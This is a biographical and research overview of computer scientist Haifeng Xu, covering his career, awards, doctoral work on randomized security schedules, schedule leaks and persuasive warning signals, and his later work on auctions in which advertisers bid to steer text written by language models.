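# Haifeng Xu: career and research from security games to the economics of AI

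## Career, research group and awards

Haifeng Xu is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Chicago, where he directs a research group, the SIGMA lab (Strategic IntelliGence for Machine Agents). He uses game theory to study how people, companies and AI systems behave when their interests differ. His papers cover topics including air marshal scheduling, auctions, data pricing and the accuracy of AI forecasts.

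Most of this work draws on three connected bodies of theory. One is game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. *Random Thoughts, With Haifeng Xu* (Paul, 2017), a profile from the engineering school where Xu earned his doctorate, gives the example of shoppers who fear a bread shortage. Each buys extra because the others might, and together they empty the shelves and cause the shortage.

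In mechanism design, the designer first picks a result, then writes rules under which self-interested people will produce it. Parents do this when they let one child cut the cake and the other choose a slice. The cutter gets whatever the other child leaves, so the cutter's best move is to cut evenly.

Information design, which researchers also call persuasion, means influencing people's decisions by choosing what to reveal and to whom, without changing the rules. Paul's example is a navigation app. If it shows every driver the same clear road, they all take it and the road jams. If it told only some of them, it could keep traffic moving, and most drivers would get home sooner.

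### From Los Angeles to Chicago

Xu received his PhD from the University of Southern California (USC) in 2018. His advisers were Milind Tambe, who led Teamcore, a group that worked on applied problems such as security, and Shaddin Dughmi, a theorist. Xu split his time between Teamcore and USC's theory group. Dughmi told Paul that Xu brought theoretical tools to Teamcore's problems and turned Teamcore's difficulties into mathematical questions that theorists would want to answer for their own sake.

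Xu described his method to Paul in similar terms. He reduces a problem to its simplest form, finds an algorithm for it, and then returns to the original. In most cases, he said, the algorithm or the principle behind it still works. The approach suits someone who wants proofs, though each time it leaves open how much of the original problem the simple version captures. He also hoped to apply game theory to international disputes and negotiation, but his later work was mostly on online markets.

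By August 2017 Xu was looking for a faculty job. *SIGecom Job Market Candidate Profiles 2018* (Gkatzelis and Hartline, 2017) includes his entry among those of eighteen candidates in economics and computation. His thesis then had the working title *On the Role of Information in Strategic Interactions*, but he finished it as *Information as a Double-Edged Sword in Strategic Interactions*. The final title better describes the thesis, which is about both exploiting an informational advantage and limiting the damage from leaks. According to the same entry, he had recently begun working with people at Google on persuasion in advertising auctions, a connection that has lasted.

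He spent the next year at Harvard. Parkes (2026), in his curriculum vitae, *David C. Parkes*, lists Xu as a postdoctoral fellow from September 2018 to July 2019, jointly with Yiling Chen. Parkes and Chen both work at the intersection of computer science and economics. Tambe moved to Harvard in August 2019, after Xu's fellowship ended. Zhe Feng, who was Parkes's doctoral student during Xu's fellowship, later became a research scientist at Google and a frequent co-author of Xu's.

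Xu joined the University of Virginia in August 2019 as the Alan Batson Assistant Professor, according to the university's staff page *Haifeng Xu*, which now lists him as a visiting professor. In 2022 he moved to the University of Chicago, with a post in both the computer science department and the Data Science Institute. He told the university that November that its interest in building new disciplines had drawn him there. The discipline he had in mind was an "economic science of data", and he hoped to connect the computer scientists with the economists at the Booth School of Business.

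Xu became an associate professor recently enough that official profiles still give different titles. The University of Chicago computer science department listed him as an associate professor by the summer of 2026, but the university's Data Science Institute page, *Haifeng Xu*, still lists him as an assistant professor. *Haifeng Xu*, a profile from the funder Schmidt Sciences, uses both titles. None of the three gives a date for the promotion.

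### The SIGMA lab

Three papers that Xu and his co-authors presented at NeurIPS 2022, one of the main machine learning conferences, give a fair idea of the range of the new lab's research.

Stephanie Schoch, Yangfeng Ji and Xu asked how much a single training example is worth to a classifier, a model that sorts things into categories. A standard tool for this is the Shapley value, a game theory formula for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Each player's share is the average amount they add on joining, taken over every possible order in which the players could join. For example, a model might be right 50% of the time with no training photos, 70% with photo A, 60% with photo B and 75% with both. Photo A adds 20 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its value is 17.5 points. Photo B adds 10 or 5, so its value is 7.5. The two values sum to the 25 points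 gained by using both photos.

Researchers usually apply the formula to overall accuracy, which can hide a photo's effects on individual classes. A cat photo that improves the recognition of cats by 10 points and worsens the recognition of dogs by 8 will look almost worthless. The team's version, CS-Shapley, focuses on the effect within the photo's own class, so a cat photo's value depends mainly on how much it helps the model to recognise cats. Xu said the team was surprised that the new valuations improved results on most of the benchmarks in the literature.

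Xu wrote the advertising paper with two Google researchers, Zhe Feng and Ashwinkumar Badanidiyuru, and with Tianxi Li of the University of Virginia, where Xu previously worked. It is about what an advertiser should bid for, and it centers on incrementality, the causal effect of showing someone an ad, measured as the chance of a purchase with the ad minus the chance without it. If a loyal customer buys 30% of the time without the ad and 32% of the time after seeing it, the ad adds 2 percentage points. For a stranger who goes from 1% to 6%, it adds 5, even though the stranger is much less likely to buy. Incrementality is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the ad, and a purchase may come long afterwards or never. The team designed a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from the results of its own actions, to estimate incrementality and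 bid accordingly.

With Jibang Wu, Weiran Shen and Fei Fang, Xu studied Stackelberg games, in which one party commits to a course of action and the other responds. Analysts normally assume they know what both sides want and work out what each will do. Xu and his co-authors instead inferred motives from observed responses, as a network defender might with an attacker. They showed that an opponent's mistakes can make its motives easier, rather than harder, to infer.

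A perfect reasoner always picks the best option, and so reveals only which option is best. Someone who errs more often when two options are close in value also reveals how close they are. Under the logit rule, a common model of imperfect choice, the probability of picking an option is proportional to e^(λu), where u is the option's value to the chooser and λ measures how reliably they choose well. If an attacker hits target A 73% of the time and target B 27%, then λ(u_A − u_B) = ln(0.73/0.27), which is about 1. The defender could not work out that number if the attacker hit A every time. This inference depends on the errors following a known pattern, and an attacker who faked mistakes could presumably turn it against the defender.

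Xu tied this range of work to a long-term aim of creating a market for data and learning algorithms, or an "Uber for machine learning". He argued that after machine learning extracts information from data, someone has to decide how to use the information and get it to the people who need it. A market is one way to decide. CS-Shapley is the most directly relevant to this aim, since buyers need some idea of what data is worth. Its valuations could not simply be used as prices, however, because sellers paid according to the score would have a reason to copy, withhold or doctor their data. A working market would need rules against that.

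The economics of data is still one of the lab's three listed themes. The second is machine learning among parties who have different information and goals and may deceive one another. The third, which continues Xu's doctoral work, is the allocation of limited resources against an adversary, for security and privacy. His funders include the National Science Foundation, the Army Research Office, the Office of Naval Research, Schmidt Sciences and Google Research. Google researchers have also co-authored papers with him, some of which study advertising auctions, in which Google has a commercial interest.

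Xu's recent work deals more with generative AI. ML Anthology's *Xu, Haifeng*, which indexes 65 of his publications, includes a 2026 paper with Bingji Yi, Qiyuan Liu and Yuwei Cheng on whether verifying synthetic data before training on it can prevent model collapse, the decline that can occur when models train on other models' output. Another 2026 paper, with Rui Ai and David Simchi-Levi, is about how to buy content when human creators and generative AI both supply it. The lab also built Prophet Arena, a test of AI forecasting.

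Jibang Wu, who co-wrote the Stackelberg paper, is the lab's best-documented graduate. As a final-year student he won a dissertation award from the university's Stigler Center, which each year gives up to five awards of $5,000 to Chicago PhD students working on political economy, regulation or the ways special interests subvert competition. According to the University of Chicago, he was the first computer science student to receive one. His subject was "strategic alignment", which means building learning systems that take account of their users' incentives. For instance, a recommendation system that promotes whatever gets the most activity ignores what users and creators are trying to achieve, and Wu blames this for echo chambers.

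Wu said that internet companies had not wanted the algorithms because adopting them would mean rebuilding much of their existing systems, and "they don't have a strong incentive to improve". He hoped that regulators would take an interest instead.

Wu is now an assistant professor at NYU Shanghai. Wu's page there, *Jibang Wu*, lists several papers with Xu, including a 2022 paper with Zhe Feng, Michael Jordan and others on information design over a sequence of decisions, and a working paper with Yifan Guo and Weijie Su on getting scientists to evaluate their own submissions honestly. Haichuan Wang, who worked with Xu as a Chicago undergraduate, has since applied game theory to AI alignment. Wang treats the reward model, which scores an AI system's answers, as an incentive scheme and asks what the best such scheme would be (*Haichuan Wang*).

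### Awards

| Year | Award | Awarding body | Given for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best student paper | AAMAS conference | A paper from his PhD years |
| 2016 | Best paper | SecMas workshop | A paper from his PhD years |
| 2017 | PhD Fellowship | Google | Doctoral research |
| 2018 | Doctoral Dissertation Award, honourable mention | SIGecom | His thesis |
| 2018 | Victor Lesser Distinguished Dissertation Award, runner-up | IFAAMAS | His thesis |
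| 2019 | Best application system demo | AAMAS conference | A software demonstration |
| 2020 | Faculty Research Award | Google | Faculty research |
| 2023 | Early Career Spotlight | IJCAI conference | His research to date |
| 2023 | AI2050 Early Career Fellowship | Schmidt Sciences | A project on generative AI and content creators |
| 2024 | Best paper | Web Conference | A paper on auctions for AI-written text |

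AAMAS is the main conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. The Chicago department credits Xu with two AAMAS prizes for 2016, best paper and best student paper, without naming the papers. In his own entry in Gkatzelis and Hartline, written a year later, Xu lists the student prize and a best paper award at SecMas, a workshop. The department's "best paper" is probably the workshop award, which is a smaller honour than a best paper prize from the main conference. Xu also lists the CAMS prize, a USC award for mathematical excellence. The Google fellowship paid for two years of his doctorate.

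Xu's two dissertation honours came from neighbouring fields that roughly match those of his two advisers. SIGecom, the Association for Computing Machinery's group for economics and computation, recognises an outstanding thesis in that field each year. Its *Doctoral Dissertation Award* lists Yannai Gonczarowski as the 2018 winner, with honourable mentions for Xu and Nika Haghtalab. The IFAAMAS foundation gives the Victor Lesser award for theses on multi-agent systems. The supervisor must nominate the thesis with three supporting references, and the foundation judges it on originality, depth, impact and writing. Fernando Santos won for a thesis on reputation and cooperation, with Xu as runner-up, according to AAMAS's *Victor Lesser Distinguished Dissertation award*. Chicago dates both honours to 2019, the year after Xu finished his thesis.

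The IJCAI Early Career Spotlight is an invited talk at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, according to an earlier recipient's entry in NTU's *Agent Mediated Intelligence Research Group*. The AI2050 fellowship funds two-year projects that would be hard to fund elsewhere, and goes to about 10 to 20 postdocs and researchers without tenure worldwide each year, according to University of Chicago's *Haifeng Xu named a AI2050 Early Career Fellow*. The name comes from a thought experiment in which it is 2050, AI has turned out very well for society, and the fellows have to say which problems people solved to get there.

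## Guard schedules and warning signals: the doctoral work

Most of Xu's doctoral work is about security games, in which a defender has more targets than guards. The defender assigns a probability to each schedule, meaning a set of targets that the guards can cover at once, and draws one schedule at random each day. The attacker watches long enough to learn the probabilities, then attacks the target with the highest expected payoff. If a guard covers a target with probability x, the attacker's expected payoff there is x times the payoff from getting caught plus (1 − x) times the payoff from finding no guard.

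Suppose one guard has to protect two buildings. The attacker gains 4 from building A or 1 from building B if it is unguarded, and nothing if caught. If the defender loses whatever the attacker gains, the best plan is to guard A 80% of the time and B 20%, which makes an attack on either worth 0.8 on average. Guarding one building more would make an attack on the other worth more than 0.8.

Tambe's Teamcore group had deployed schedulers of this kind before Xu worked on them. An and Tambe list three in *Game Theory for Security*. ARMOR had randomised checkpoints and canine patrols at Los Angeles International Airport since 2007, IRIS had assigned US air marshals to international flights since 2009, and PROTECT had planned Coast Guard patrols in Boston since 2011. Two more were being tested, one for airport security staff and one for ticket inspectors on the Los Angeles Metro.

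Nobody can run a controlled experiment on terrorist attacks, so Teamcore mostly compared its software with human schedulers and simple randomization. Tambe described the results in *Milind Tambe on game theory in security applications*, a 2014 interview with MIRI, an AI safety institute. In one test on the Los Angeles Metro, human schedulers took almost a day to plan patrols for 90 officers, and outside evaluators rated the software's plan higher without knowing which plan was which. In another, over 21 days of patrols, the game-theoretic schedules caught significantly more fare evaders than a mostly random alternative. These results are decent evidence for the general approach, but they concern the earlier scheduling software, not Xu's additions to it.

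Those schedulers relied on the assumption that the attacker knows the odds but sees nothing of the day's actual schedule. Xu dropped that assumption in his dissertation, *Information as a Double-Edged Sword in Strategic Interactions* (2018). Half of the dissertation is about what to do when part of the schedule leaks, and the other half about revealing part of it on purpose.

### When part of the schedule leaks

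Suppose a defender has two guards for four targets and wants a guard at each target half the time. The defender can toss a coin to choose between two schedules, {1,2} and {3,4}, or pick at random from all six possible pairs of targets. Each target is in three of the six pairs, so both plans give the same coverage, and an attacker who knows only the odds succeeds half the time against either.

An attacker may find out whether target 1 has a guard today. Under the coin toss, the attacker then knows the whole schedule and can always find an open target. Under the six-pair plan, a guard at target 1 leaves three possible pairs, {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4}, so each of the other targets still has a guard with probability 1/3. If target 1 has no guard, each of the others has one with probability 2/3.

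How much the leak hurts the defender depends on whether the attacker can still strike target 1. If target 1 was a flight that has already left, the attacker's chance of success is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2, the same as with no leak. If target 1 is still there, the chance rises to 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/6, which is still better for the defender than the coin toss.

Entropy measures this difference in unpredictability. If the schedules have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. Two equally likely schedules give 1 bit, and six give log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

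The older software tended towards the coin-toss end because its fast algorithms handled the enormous number of possible schedules by using as few of them as possible. Tambe's example of 20 marshals and 1,000 flights allows about 3 × 10⁴¹ schedules. Xu showed the risk for air marshals, who usually fly round trips. In his example, one marshal is available for two outbound flights, A1 and A2, and two return flights, B1 and B2. The defender wants a marshal on A1 and B1 with probability 2/3 each, and on A2 and B2 with probability 1/3 each. A typical algorithm would assign the marshal to A1 and B1 two-thirds of the time and to A2 and B2 the rest. A passenger who tweets about the marshal on A2 therefore reveals that B1 will be unprotected.

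The maximum-entropy plan uses all four round trips, with probabilities 4/9 for A1–B1, 2/9 each for A1–B2 and A2–B1, and 1/9 for A2–B2. The marshal on A2 now returns on B1 with probability 2/3, the same as without the tweet. Some correlation remains, since a marshal on A2 cannot also be on A1. Xu proved that this is unavoidable. When a fixed number of guards are all in use, learning the status of one target always reduces the total uncertainty about the others, unless that status was already certain.

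If the defender knows which target leaks, maximum entropy is not the best response. In another of Xu's examples, there are four targets and two guards, and target 1 leaks. A crude two-schedule plan gives the defender an average payoff of −4/3. Spreading the same coverage over all six pairs of targets improves this to −8/9. The best plan changes the coverage so that target 1 is always guarded. The leak then reveals nothing, and the average payoff rises to −1/3.

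Finding such plans is hard in general. In the simplest games without leaks, the defender only has to choose how often to cover each target. Leaks mean the defender also has to track how often guards cover each pair of targets together. Xu showed that optimising over the achievable pair frequencies is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time and most experts believe none exists. This problem is at least as hard as finding the group of k people in a social network with the most friendships among them.

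In the introduction to his dissertation, Xu describes the leak problem itself as intractable. He is more careful in the chapter with the proofs, where he calls the result strong evidence of intractability and leaves open whether computing the defender's best plan is NP-hard.

He found two ways around the difficulty. If only a few targets could leak, an exact algorithm is practical, although part of its computation doubles with each additional target that could leak. Alternatively, a defender with a large force can add about 58% more guards, which is enough to keep every target at least as well protected as it would have been without a leak, whichever single target leaks.

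Xu also had practical objections to planning for a particular leak. A defender who knew where the leak was could probably just fix it, and an attacker could spread false rumours of a leak to draw guards away from the real target.

In Xu's alternative, the defender first works out the best coverage for each target as if nothing could leak, then picks the most random (maximum-entropy) plan that achieves it. An agency can therefore keep its existing software and replace only the last stage.

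In the most random plan, each target gets a weight, and the probability of a schedule is proportional to the product of its targets' weights. Researchers already knew this. The difficulty is computational, because finding the right weights means adding up those products over every possible schedule. When guards can go anywhere, a standard shortcut works. Let T(i, j) be the sum over all ways to place i guards among the first j targets. Either target j has no guard or it has one, so

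T(i, j) = T(i, j − 1) + w_j × T(i − 1, j − 1),

where w_j is the weight of target j. A small table of these sums replaces the astronomical list.

The same table then produces the day's schedule, one target at a time. With two guards, four targets and equal weights of 1, T(2, 4) = 6 and T(1, 3) = 3, so target 4 gets a guard with probability 3/6. If it does, one guard remains for three targets, and target 3 gets that guard with probability 1/3. Both probabilities match those in the six-pair plan.

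Air marshal assignments are harder to count because different pairings can cover the same flights. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 protects the same four flights as pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, so a naive count would include that set twice. Xu sorted outbound flights by arrival time and return flights by departure time, and proved that each feasible set of flights then has exactly one pairing in which no two trips cross. Counting only those pairings gives the right total, and the algorithm's running time grows polynomially with the number of flights and marshals.

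Xu compared five methods for the setting where guards can go anywhere, using checkpoint data from Los Angeles airport and simulated games with 20 targets and 10 guards. All the games were zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. He measured the defender's payoff as the chance of a leak rose from 0 to 1. With the exact solution, the defender lost about half as much to leaks as with the traditional method in the simulations, and about 65% as much on the airport data. The maximum-entropy method nearly matched the exact solution in simulations where any target might leak at random, and it took seconds, while the exact solution took about three minutes per game. When only five targets could leak, the defender lost very little with the exact solution, and Xu recommended it for such cases.

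A much simpler method, a variant of the traditional sampler, gave almost the same results as the maximum-entropy method in every test. The traditional sampler lays the targets' coverage probabilities end to end along a line, picks a random offset, and selects the target at that offset in each unit of length. With four targets at 1/2 each, this produces only two schedules. Xu's variant shuffles the targets before each draw, so all six pairs can occur. Most of the benefit seems to come from using many schedules, with exact entropy maximisation adding little, at least where guards can go anywhere.

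Xu wrote in August 2018 that the air marshal software had gone to the Federal Air Marshal Service and was in "pre-deployment evaluation". A related algorithm for ranger patrols was part of PAWS, an anti-poaching system being tested in several national parks in Africa. A year earlier, Paul had suggested in a university profile that Xu might have the best security algorithm around, but the university was praising its own student, and the profile does not mention any agency using the algorithm.

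### Warning an attacker on purpose

The other half of the dissertation is about information design. Suppose a target has a guard with probability 1/3. An attacker gains 1 by attacking an unguarded target, loses 1 by attacking a guarded one, and gets 0 by staying away. With no other information, the expected payoff from attacking is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so the attacker always attacks and succeeds two-thirds of the time.

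Now the defender puts up a warning sign whenever there is a guard, and also half the time when there is not.

- The sign is up with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.
- When it is up, the chance that there is a guard is (1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 1/2.
- Attacking past the sign is therefore worth 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, and the attacker stays away, assuming that ties go to the defender.
- The sign is down with probability 1/3. There is certainly no guard then, so the attacker attacks and succeeds.

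The attacker's success rate falls from 2/3 to 1/3 with no extra guards. The defender can break the tie by bluffing 49% of the time instead of 50%. Attacking past the sign then becomes a losing bet, and the success rate rises only to 34%. But the defender cannot bluff much more than half the time. If the sign were always up, it would carry no information, and the attacker would go back to attacking every time.

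The attacker's average gain is still 1/3, as it was before the signs, because they give up attacks that would have succeeded despite the sign but also no longer get caught. Xu proved that this holds for any target with a given level of coverage, as long as the defender uses the best possible signals.

The signs help the defender only if a successful attack hurts the defender more than a capture helps. If the defender loses L from a successful attack and gains C from a capture, the average payoff is (C − 2L)/3 without signs and −L/3 with them, a gain of (L − C)/3. In a zero-sum game L equals C, so the gain is zero, and Xu proved that this holds for zero-sum security games in general. He also found that if the attacker would normally stay away, and the defender cares a lot about captures and little about the target, the best signals lure the attacker in.

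His main application was fare evasion on the Los Angeles Metro, which cost an estimated $5.6 million a year. In his example, which uses made-up payoffs, 10 inspectors cover 50 stations. An evader who isn't caught gains 2 and the transit police lose 2; an evader who is caught loses 6 and the police gain 2. Random inspections alone deter no one, and the police average −1.2 per potential evader. If the police also put up an "inspection in progress" sign at every inspected station and just under three-quarters of the others, potential evaders who see a sign buy a ticket, and the average improves to about −0.4. Xu also simulated 24,200 random games. Signs helped most where the defender put little value on captures, in some cases raising the defender's payoff by about half. The evidence for warning signs comes from proofs and simulations, since the software that Xu reports delivering or testing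 in the field addresses leaks.

All of this depends on how the attacker thinks, and in particular on the attacker knowing how often the sign is a bluff. Xu argued that people learn this from repeated contact with the system and that attackers share what they know. That is plausible for commuters, and for poachers, who in many places face light penalties and try again, but much less so for terrorists, who may attack only once. Tambe told MIRI that nobody knew how much surveillance attackers did, and he counted this among the field's open problems.

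The attacker also has to reason exactly, and the best signals leave them indifferent between attacking and retreating. PROTECT had already replaced the perfect reasoner with one who makes the kind of errors that Xu later used to infer opponents' motives. Under the logit rule, an attacker facing a tie attacks half the time. In the example above, even an otherwise near-perfect attacker would then succeed about half the time, which is better for the defender than 2/3 but much worse than the 1/3 expected with a perfect reasoner. The defender could recover some of the difference by bluffing less often.

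The attacker must also believe the signals, and the defender is always tempted to bluff more. Xu argued that a defender who bluffed too often would lose credibility, and attackers would start to ignore the signals. He added that drones, which could flash warnings at poachers, would run fixed software, so the defender could not cheat from day to day. This reply is reasonable, but poachers cannot read the code and would still have to learn from experience how often a warning is a bluff.

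Xu's model also assumes that the attacker approaches one target and sees only the signal there, which seems more fragile than any of these assumptions. An attacker who could check several signs first, such as a fare evader with friends texting from other stations, would look for one that was down, because that target is certainly open. With three independent targets like the one above, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, which is slightly worse for the defender than having no signs at all.

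### When the best signals are easy to compute

Xu's signs are a case of Bayesian persuasion, a model that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. A sender knows the state of the world, such as where the guards are, and commits to a rule for what to reveal. A receiver sees the signal, updates their beliefs and acts. Economists had studied what the best rule looks like, and Xu and Dughmi asked whether a computer could find it in a reasonable time.

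The sender never needs more signals than the receiver has actions, so each signal can be a recommendation, such as "attack" or "stay away". The best rule maximises the sender's payoff while making every recommendation worth following. If the possible states fit in a list, finding this rule is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. But the list can be very long. Twenty sites with three possible conditions each give about 3.5 billion states. The dissertation's main theorems for a single receiver cover cases with such long lists.

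| What the sender knows about the receiver's options | Finding the best signals |
|---|---|
| A full list of states and their probabilities | Efficient |
| Options are independent and share the same odds | Efficient, even though the list would be too long to write out |
| Options are independent but have different odds | Computing the sender's best payoff is #P-hard, a class thought to be even harder than NP-hard |
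| Any distribution, known only through random samples | Efficient to within a small error |

The efficient method for identical odds comes from auction theory. Recommending one of several options is mathematically similar to awarding one item to one of several bidders, so Xu could reuse existing auction algorithms. He proved that this link fails when the odds differ, even though the auction results still hold in that case.

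The small error in the last row means that the sender may fall slightly short of the best payoff and the receiver may lose slightly by following the advice. Xu proved that an algorithm with access only to samples cannot guarantee to eliminate either loss with any fixed number of samples. The receiver's loss matters for security because an attacker who would gain a little by ignoring a warning may well ignore it.

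Xu showed that choosing a guard schedule and a set of signals together reduces to a set of linear programs similar to those for choosing a schedule alone. This is because, with the best signals, more coverage of a target never hurts the defender there. Without signals, more coverage can hurt, since extra guards may scare off an attacker whom the defender would have preferred to catch. Adding drones that both watch and signal makes the problem NP-hard, even in zero-sum games.

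With several receivers, the sender's success can depend heavily on whether it can talk to them separately. Suppose nine investors are considering a project that is good with probability 1/10. Each gains 1 by investing in a good project and loses 1 by investing in a bad one, and the sender needs only one of them to invest. In private, the sender can recommend a good project to everyone and a bad one to a single investor chosen at random. Anyone who hears the recommendation then faces even odds and, assuming that indifferent investors follow the recommendation, invests, so the sender always succeeds. If all nine must get the same message, the sender can succeed at most 20% of the time.

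Public messages can also be much harder to optimise than private ones. If the sender wants as many people as possible to invest, an efficient algorithm finds the best private messages, but Xu proved that finding public messages that get within a constant factor of the best result is NP-hard.

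## Auctions for AI-written text and competition with human creators

Since his doctorate, Xu has moved from studying attackers to studying advertisers and content creators. He won the Web Conference prize for *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023), which he wrote with four Google researchers while he was visiting faculty at Google Research. The paper is about how several advertisers could pay to influence a single piece of text, and it starts with an ad space on a web page or in a chatbot.

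If an airline and a resort both wanted the same ad space, an ordinary auction would give all of it to the higher bidder. A language model could instead write one sentence that advertises both the flight and the hotel, with more emphasis on whichever company bid more.

Auction theory usually starts from how much each bidder values each possible outcome, but nobody can put a value on every possible paragraph. However, an advertiser may have a language model that writes its ads, and the probabilities the model assigns to different texts roughly indicate which ones the advertiser would like.

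### How the token auction works

The auction runs once for every token.

1. Each advertiser's model reads the text so far and gives a probability for every possible next token.
2. The auctioneer combines these distributions into one, giving more weight to higher bids.
3. The auctioneer draws a token from the combined distribution, adds it to the text and works out what each advertiser owes.
4. The process repeats until the models produce an end marker.

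Suppose there are only two possible next tokens. Advertiser A bids 2, and its model gives them probabilities of (0.8, 0.2). Advertiser B bids 1, and its model gives (0.2, 0.8). A bid-weighted average gives the first token a probability of (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2)/3 = 0.6 and the second a probability of 0.4.

Dütting and colleagues assumed very little about what advertisers want. An advertiser prefers one distribution over tokens to another if, on every token, the first is at least as close to the advertiser's own distribution and errs in the same direction. For example, an advertiser whose model gives (0.6, 0.4) prefers (0.7, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2). The assumption does not rank (0.5, 0.5) against (0.8, 0.2). Of these two, (0.8, 0.2) is further from the advertiser's distribution, but it favours the same token as the advertiser's model.

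They then set two conditions for a reasonable auction. First, an advertiser should pay more if and only if it gets a better distribution. Second, if one bid gets a better distribution than another against some set of rival bids, it should never get a worse one against any other set. They proved that every auction meeting both conditions is equivalent, after relabelling the bids, to one in which a higher bid never gets the bidder a worse distribution. Combining rules with this property, such as the bid-weighted average, are called monotone.

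The payments adapt the second-price auction, in which the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. In the example, the first token would have a probability of 0.2 if A bid nothing, and A's bid of 2 raises this to 0.6. The auctioneer could draw a random number between 0 and 1 and pick the first token if the number is below its probability.

- Below 0.2, the first token would have come up anyway, so A pays nothing.
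- Above 0.6, the second token comes up despite A's bid, so A again pays nothing.
- In between, A's bid changed the token, and A pays the smallest bid that would have done so. For a draw of 0.5 that is 1, because equal bids give each token a probability of 0.5.

On average A pays about 0.26 for this token, and by the same method B pays about 0.09. In general, an advertiser that bids b pays an average of

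½ ∫₀ᵇ [D(b′) − D(b)] db′,

where D(b) is the sum, over all tokens, of the gaps between the probabilities the advertiser wants and those it gets by bidding b. (The paper prints the two distances the other way round, which would make the payments negative.)

Dütting and colleagues proved that a sampling scheme of this kind exists for each advertiser under any monotone rule. They also found cases where no single scheme works for all advertisers at once, so the explanation "you pay only if your bid changed the word" may need a different hypothetical draw for each advertiser, though the average payments stay the same.

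### What advertisers can still misreport

The theorems show that an advertiser cannot get a better distribution by bidding less, and that no other bid would get it a better distribution for a lower average payment. If the advertiser gained a fixed amount each time its bid switched the token, its best bid for that token would be that amount, as in an ordinary second-price auction. There is no general theorem that honest bidding is best, because the assumed preferences do not include a money value that an advertiser could honestly bid.

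The theorems do not rule out advertisers misreporting their distributions. Dütting and colleagues assume that the auctioneer already knows every advertiser's model, and argue that advertisers could not meaningfully manipulate token probabilities to get a better text because language models are so opaque.

The example above suggests that this is too optimistic. If A submits a model that gives the first token a probability of 1 and halves its bid from 2 to 1, the combined distribution is still (0.6, 0.4), but A's average payment falls from about 0.26 to about 0.15. An advertiser could try this by tuning its model to promote the brand more strongly, without planning the rest of the text. The argument is stronger for long passages, where an exaggerated model might also write a worse ad.

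The theorems also treat each token separately. A bid that changes one token changes the input every model uses to predict the next one, so the best bid for a single token may not be the best for the whole paragraph.

### A second combining rule, and a demonstration

The alternative rule is a weighted geometric mean. It raises each advertiser's probability for a token to the power of that advertiser's share of the bids, multiplies the results, and rescales the products to sum to 1. In the two-token example it gives about (0.61, 0.39), almost the same as the average. The two rules differ most when one model gives a token a probability near zero, which can pull the geometric mean close to zero even if the other models give the token a high probability.

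Averaging mimics training one model on all the advertisers' data, mixed in proportion to their bids, and the geometric mean mimics reinforcement learning on a bid-weighted mix of their rewards. But the geometric mean is not monotone, so the second-price payments do not extend to it. For example, if two advertisers' models give three tokens probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), equal bids produce a probability of 5/9 for the first token, although both advertisers want 1/2.

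The team tried both rules on a modified version of Google's Bard, prompting the same model differently for each made-up brand. With Alpha Airlines and Beta Resort, averaging produced joint ads when the airline's share of the bids was between 40% and 75%. The geometric mean did so only at 45% and 50%.

With two competing hotels, neither rule produced an ad for both, but averaging sometimes garbled their names, producing a nonexistent "Gamma Resort" and "Beta Hotel". This is a risk of mixing models one token at a time, since one model can supply the first half of a name and another the second. The team expected further training to fix it. Some ads also included discounts that were not in the prompts, such as 20% off all flights. The demonstration showed that bids can steer a text fairly smoothly, but the team did not test whether readers would click on the ads or how advertisers would bid.

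### What came after

The most common criticism of token auctions has been the amount of communication and computation they require. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) objected that bidding token by token needs more communication than bidding on a finished text. Averaging reduces the computation, because the auctioneer can pick one advertiser at random in proportion to the bids and run only that advertiser's model, but calculating the payments still requires running all the models. *PILA* (2026) classes token auctions as mainly theoretical work that is impractical for generating ads.

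Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), who work on online shopping at Alibaba, made a similar objection in *LLM-Auction*. Their alternative is to train the model to take bids into account, so that a single run writes an answer that includes the ads. Each advertiser pays its bid multiplied by its expected results, such as clicks. This takes little computation, but advertisers who want to maximise profit would bid less than their true value. Unlike the token auction, paying for results also ties the price to the finished text. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, treats scoring a finished text as a separate problem.

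Speed is another problem, since a live auction has to wait for the slowest advertiser's model. In *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed setting each advertiser's "strength" in advance, perhaps hourly or daily. The platform tests combinations of strengths on sample conversations, picks the one with the most total value to advertisers and users, and charges each advertiser for the loss it imposes on everyone else. Reporting honestly is then approximately the best strategy for each advertiser. This method is faster, but every conversation gets the same strengths until the next update.

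*Token-Level Advertising* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the token-by-token approach and addressed incentives over the whole text. In its auction, each advertiser reports how much every possible next token would be worth to it, given what could follow. The platform keeps a running probability that each advertiser will win. For each token, it picks an advertiser using those probabilities and draws the token from the distribution implied by that advertiser's reports. It then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. If advertisers A and B start with equal probabilities and the chosen token was twice as likely under A's reports, A's probability of winning rises from 1/2 to 2/3. One advertiser wins at the end and gets a link in the text.

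New reports must be consistent with the value that the advertiser gave earlier, so it cannot change its claims once the text has turned in its favour. The team proved that, under this rule, an advertiser that has been truthful so far does best to stay truthful, whatever the others do. This is a much stronger guarantee than the original auction had. But few advertisers could calculate such reports, so in practice the platform's own model would estimate them, and advertisers would have to trust the company that collects their payments.

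In simulations with searches about workouts, vacations and cars, this auction raised average revenue to 0.83, compared with 0.75 for the best alternative, with text of similar quality. Total welfare rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. The values came from a prediction model, not real customers, and the comparison did not include the original token auction.

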